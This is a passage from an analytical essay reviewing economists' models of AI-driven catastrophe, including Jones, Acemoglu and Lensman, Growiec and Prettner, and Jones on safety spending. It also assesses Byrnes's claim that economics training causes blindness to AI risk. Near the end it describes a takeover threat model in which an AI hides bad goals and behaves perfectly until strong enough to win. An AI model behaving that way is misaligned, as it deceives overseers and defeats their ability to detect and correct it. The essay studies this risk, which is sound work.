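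The growth models also count against the idea that the label is to blame. Korinek and Suh call AI capital, and their model still produces a collapse in wages followed by growth of 18 percent a year. Calling AI labor doesn't give it motives either. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham supposes that the American economy gains 100 million AI workers, each as good as a person, and that their number then doubles every year. If labor earns two-thirds of income, each doubling of the workforce raises output by about 59 percent even before firms invest in more equipment. Cunningham puts the increase at a third, which is too low. Soon the economy is doubling every year or so, but the AI workers in the equations have no aims and never take anything from people. An economist who wanted to include a conflict would have to write down an objective for the AI and some means of using force, whether the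 model counted AI as capital or labor.

Byrnes also criticized Acemoglu's ten-year productivity estimate for assuming, without saying so, that no new technique will go far beyond today's language models. The criticism of the estimate is fair, but Acemoglu has also co-written a paper that starts from a 20 percent chance of disaster. Several economists have modeled catastrophe, and their conclusions are often more cautious than a reader of Byrnes's essay would expect.

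### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. Each year of use carries the same probability of extinction, δ. The chance that people survive T years of use is e^(−δT), and if they do, they are e^(0.1T) times as rich as at the start.

The answer depends on how people value their lives compared with their spending. American regulators use a figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, who might have 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of using the AI adds g, the growth rate, to consumption and costs δ times the value of life. Society should therefore continue until

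value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g/δ

If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the right side is 10. The left side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. With log utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, it rises slowly. Society uses the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, society stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, the right side is 5, which is already below the left side's starting value of 6, so society should never use the AI.

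Jones also considers a single gamble, in which extinction either happens at once or never. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion above 1, happiness has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth. Longer lives are worth far more, because people are then weighing a risk of death against extra years of life. This result depends on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse.

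Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as made up, and uses them only to show how the tradeoff works. The AI in this model has no goals. It makes people richer and may kill them, and the result doesn't depend on why. Jones also leaves out spending money on safety or waiting until the risk is lower.

### Adopting slowly and watching for trouble

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let people wait and learn. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20 percent chance of turning out to have seriously harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping with cyberattacks. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back, and the yearly damage from a sector is one to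 five times what it produces.

Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where the technology could do the least harm and add the others as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, this gradual adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year.

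If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology also does more damage. In a sector where the damage is three times output, getting stuck with the slower-improving technology costs the equivalent of about 190 years of the sector's current output at a 4 percent discount rate. Getting stuck with the faster-improving one costs about 1,050 years of output, because the damage grows at almost the discount rate.

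Firms left alone would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, at different rates in different sectors if possible. Where that isn't practical, a regulator could keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

In this model the disaster is misuse by people, so the AI again needs no goals. The yearly chance of disaster is the same whether one sector has adopted the technology or all have. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this is a simplification, since early adoption might increase the danger or help people learn about it.

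### Giving the AI an objective

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do give the AI goals. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it.) They argue that explosive growth is possible only if AI takes over management, politics and military command, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold everything up. People would then depend on the AI having the right goals. The chance of a catastrophe is

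p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all work arrives within some period, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ is the chance that goals that are right at first later go wrong and nobody can correct them. Setting all four to 50 percent gives a p(doom) of about 19 percent.

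The simplest kind of failure uses the same mathematics as a household deciding how much to save. The AI chooses C† to maximize

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†) dt, where capital grows by Y − C† − δK

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and C† is whatever the AI wants. C† replaces C, which in a growth model would be human consumption. Nothing in the problem then keeps people alive, so they die even though the AI is not hostile to them. In other versions, the AI's goal omits something people need, such as oxygen, or includes something that kills them. The AI might also ignore dangerous side effects of growth, or stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

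Growiec and Prettner then ask how much extinction risk a planner who cares only about people would accept to raise growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would accept a risk of 0.28 percent. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

These two results are much less reliable than they look. They imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life has no value, apparently because the calculation measures consumption in dollars and sets that threshold at a dollar a year. Happiness in this model has a ceiling, and people that far above the threshold have almost reached it, so growth can make them very little happier. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's figure and everything else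 unchanged, the planner would accept a risk of about 16 percent, or certain extinction after 63 years.

The case for spending on safety holds up better. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with log utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, this falls only to about 80 percent. (The share is so high partly because people growing richer by 30 percent a year would soon make up the loss.)

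In Growiec and Prettner's paper, the AI's objective explains why people die but has little effect on the calculations. Most of the results depend only on a probability and a date. Growiec and Prettner don't derive their four probabilities from the AI's objective or from people's efforts to stop it, and they describe the values they chose as rough guesses.

### What a fixed probability leaves out

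A fixed probability of catastrophe may be enough for deciding whether to use a technology at all. If a machine has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, it matters little to that decision whether the cause is a design flaw or a hidden goal. But a fixed probability doesn't help in choosing safeguards, because by assumption nothing people do will change it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, drops that assumption and lets spending lower the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that comes to 5 or 6 percent of GDP a year, assuming the money removes all of the risk. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent.

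The March 2025 draft also contains a full model, and in its main example the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That figure looks too high. By the draft's own formula, the spending would cut the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person, but it would cost about $134,000 per person. The model seems to count ten years of lost consumption as only one. Jones's broader point, that a small risk to everyone's life can justify a lot of spending, doesn't depend on this example, but it does depend on how much the spending reduces the risk.

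| Model | What causes the disaster | What changes the risk | What the AI wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Using AI | How long people use it | Not included |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | People misusing AI | Nothing, though people learn about it | Not included |
| Jones on safety spending | AI, for any reason | Spending on safety | Not included |
| Growiec and Prettner | Wrong goals, side effects or breakdown | Mostly fixed in advance; growth raises it in one version | Included, but mostly reduced to a probability |

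None of these models includes an AI that responds to what people do. In the earlier example of theft, the AI gained from seizing property only if its chance of success was above 40 percent. Slightly better security could therefore eliminate the risk, and a slightly more capable AI could restore it. If the chance of success rose from 35 percent to 45 percent, the risk of losing the property would jump from zero to 45 percent. There would be no past thefts from which to predict the jump.

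An AI that waited to act on bad goals would also undermine Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to learn from experience. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI has bad goals, and that an AI with bad goals would behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win. After 40 years without harm, the chance would still be 20 percent. People who applied Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would think it had fallen to 3 percent, and by then they would have installed the AI in every sector. Byrnes's question about whether friendliness would last concerns this danger.

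The charge against the capital convention is partly right. Economists who treat AI as a technology can still take extinction seriously, but the convention makes it natural to treat extinction like an industrial accident, with a probability that someone else has to supply.

### Is economics training to blame?

Byrnes claims that economists' models leave things out and that studying economics causes this blind spot. Byrnes bases the causal claim on anecdotal evidence from conversations with economists and the writings of prominent ones, and has accepted that it may not fit every economist and that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are just as mistaken about AGI. One commenter, an economist, found colleagues slower to grasp the consequences of AGI than people picked at random. Another pointed out that doubt about superintelligence is normal throughout academia and that a growing number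 of economists study the possible effects of AI that powerful.

Even economists in that group may have little to say about catastrophe. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an economist divides the subject into the good (growth), the bad (lost jobs and inequality) and the ugly (AI's risks and the problem of aligning it), and admits to not having much to say about the ugly. That could be a blind spot, or the speaker may just be sticking to economics.

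Cunningham, an economist, has changed his mind about how much AGI would matter. After two years of working on the economics of AI, he realized that he had never asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He expects economist friends to find his new view obviously wrong and AI friends to find it obviously right, which supports Byrnes's picture of the profession. Cunningham's training may have delayed the question, but it also helped him answer it, because he then put AGI into standard economic models and found that they predict an upheaval.

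Cunningham also quotes the economist John Horton, who expects AI to be great for workers and consumers because technology mostly has been in the past. A person could hold this view based on history alone, without using the concepts of capital and labor.

Surveys of AI specialists suggest that the tool view isn't limited to economists. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2025 study by Field, which found AI experts divided between those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that they can't. Part of the disagreement came from how familiar the experts were with the main arguments about AI safety. If the same is true of economists, they may discount catastrophe because they haven't read those arguments, which would be easier to fix than their training. AI researchers as a group do take the risk seriously. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them that Jones cites,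 the median estimate of the risk to humanity's existence was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Cunningham discusses, asked experts to imagine AI surpassing humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They expected only about 1.5 percent of extra GDP growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with a slow-progress scenario. Some people explain such modest forecasts by saying that AGI could either raise GDP or wreck it. Cunningham replies that the experts' 10th-percentile forecasts for growth should then be very low, but they were higher with rapid AI progress than in the overall forecast. So the experts don't seem to have given much weight to an economic collapse. However, Cunningham reports the answers of experts in general, so we can't tell from them whether economists worry less than others.

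A fairer test would be to ask economists and AI researchers the same question about the same imagined technology. For example, if AI could do every job by 2040, how likely is it that people would lose control of it? If economists still gave lower probabilities, doubts that AI will become this capable couldn't fully explain the difference. That result still wouldn't prove that economics courses were responsible, because people who worry less about such risks may be more likely to become economists.
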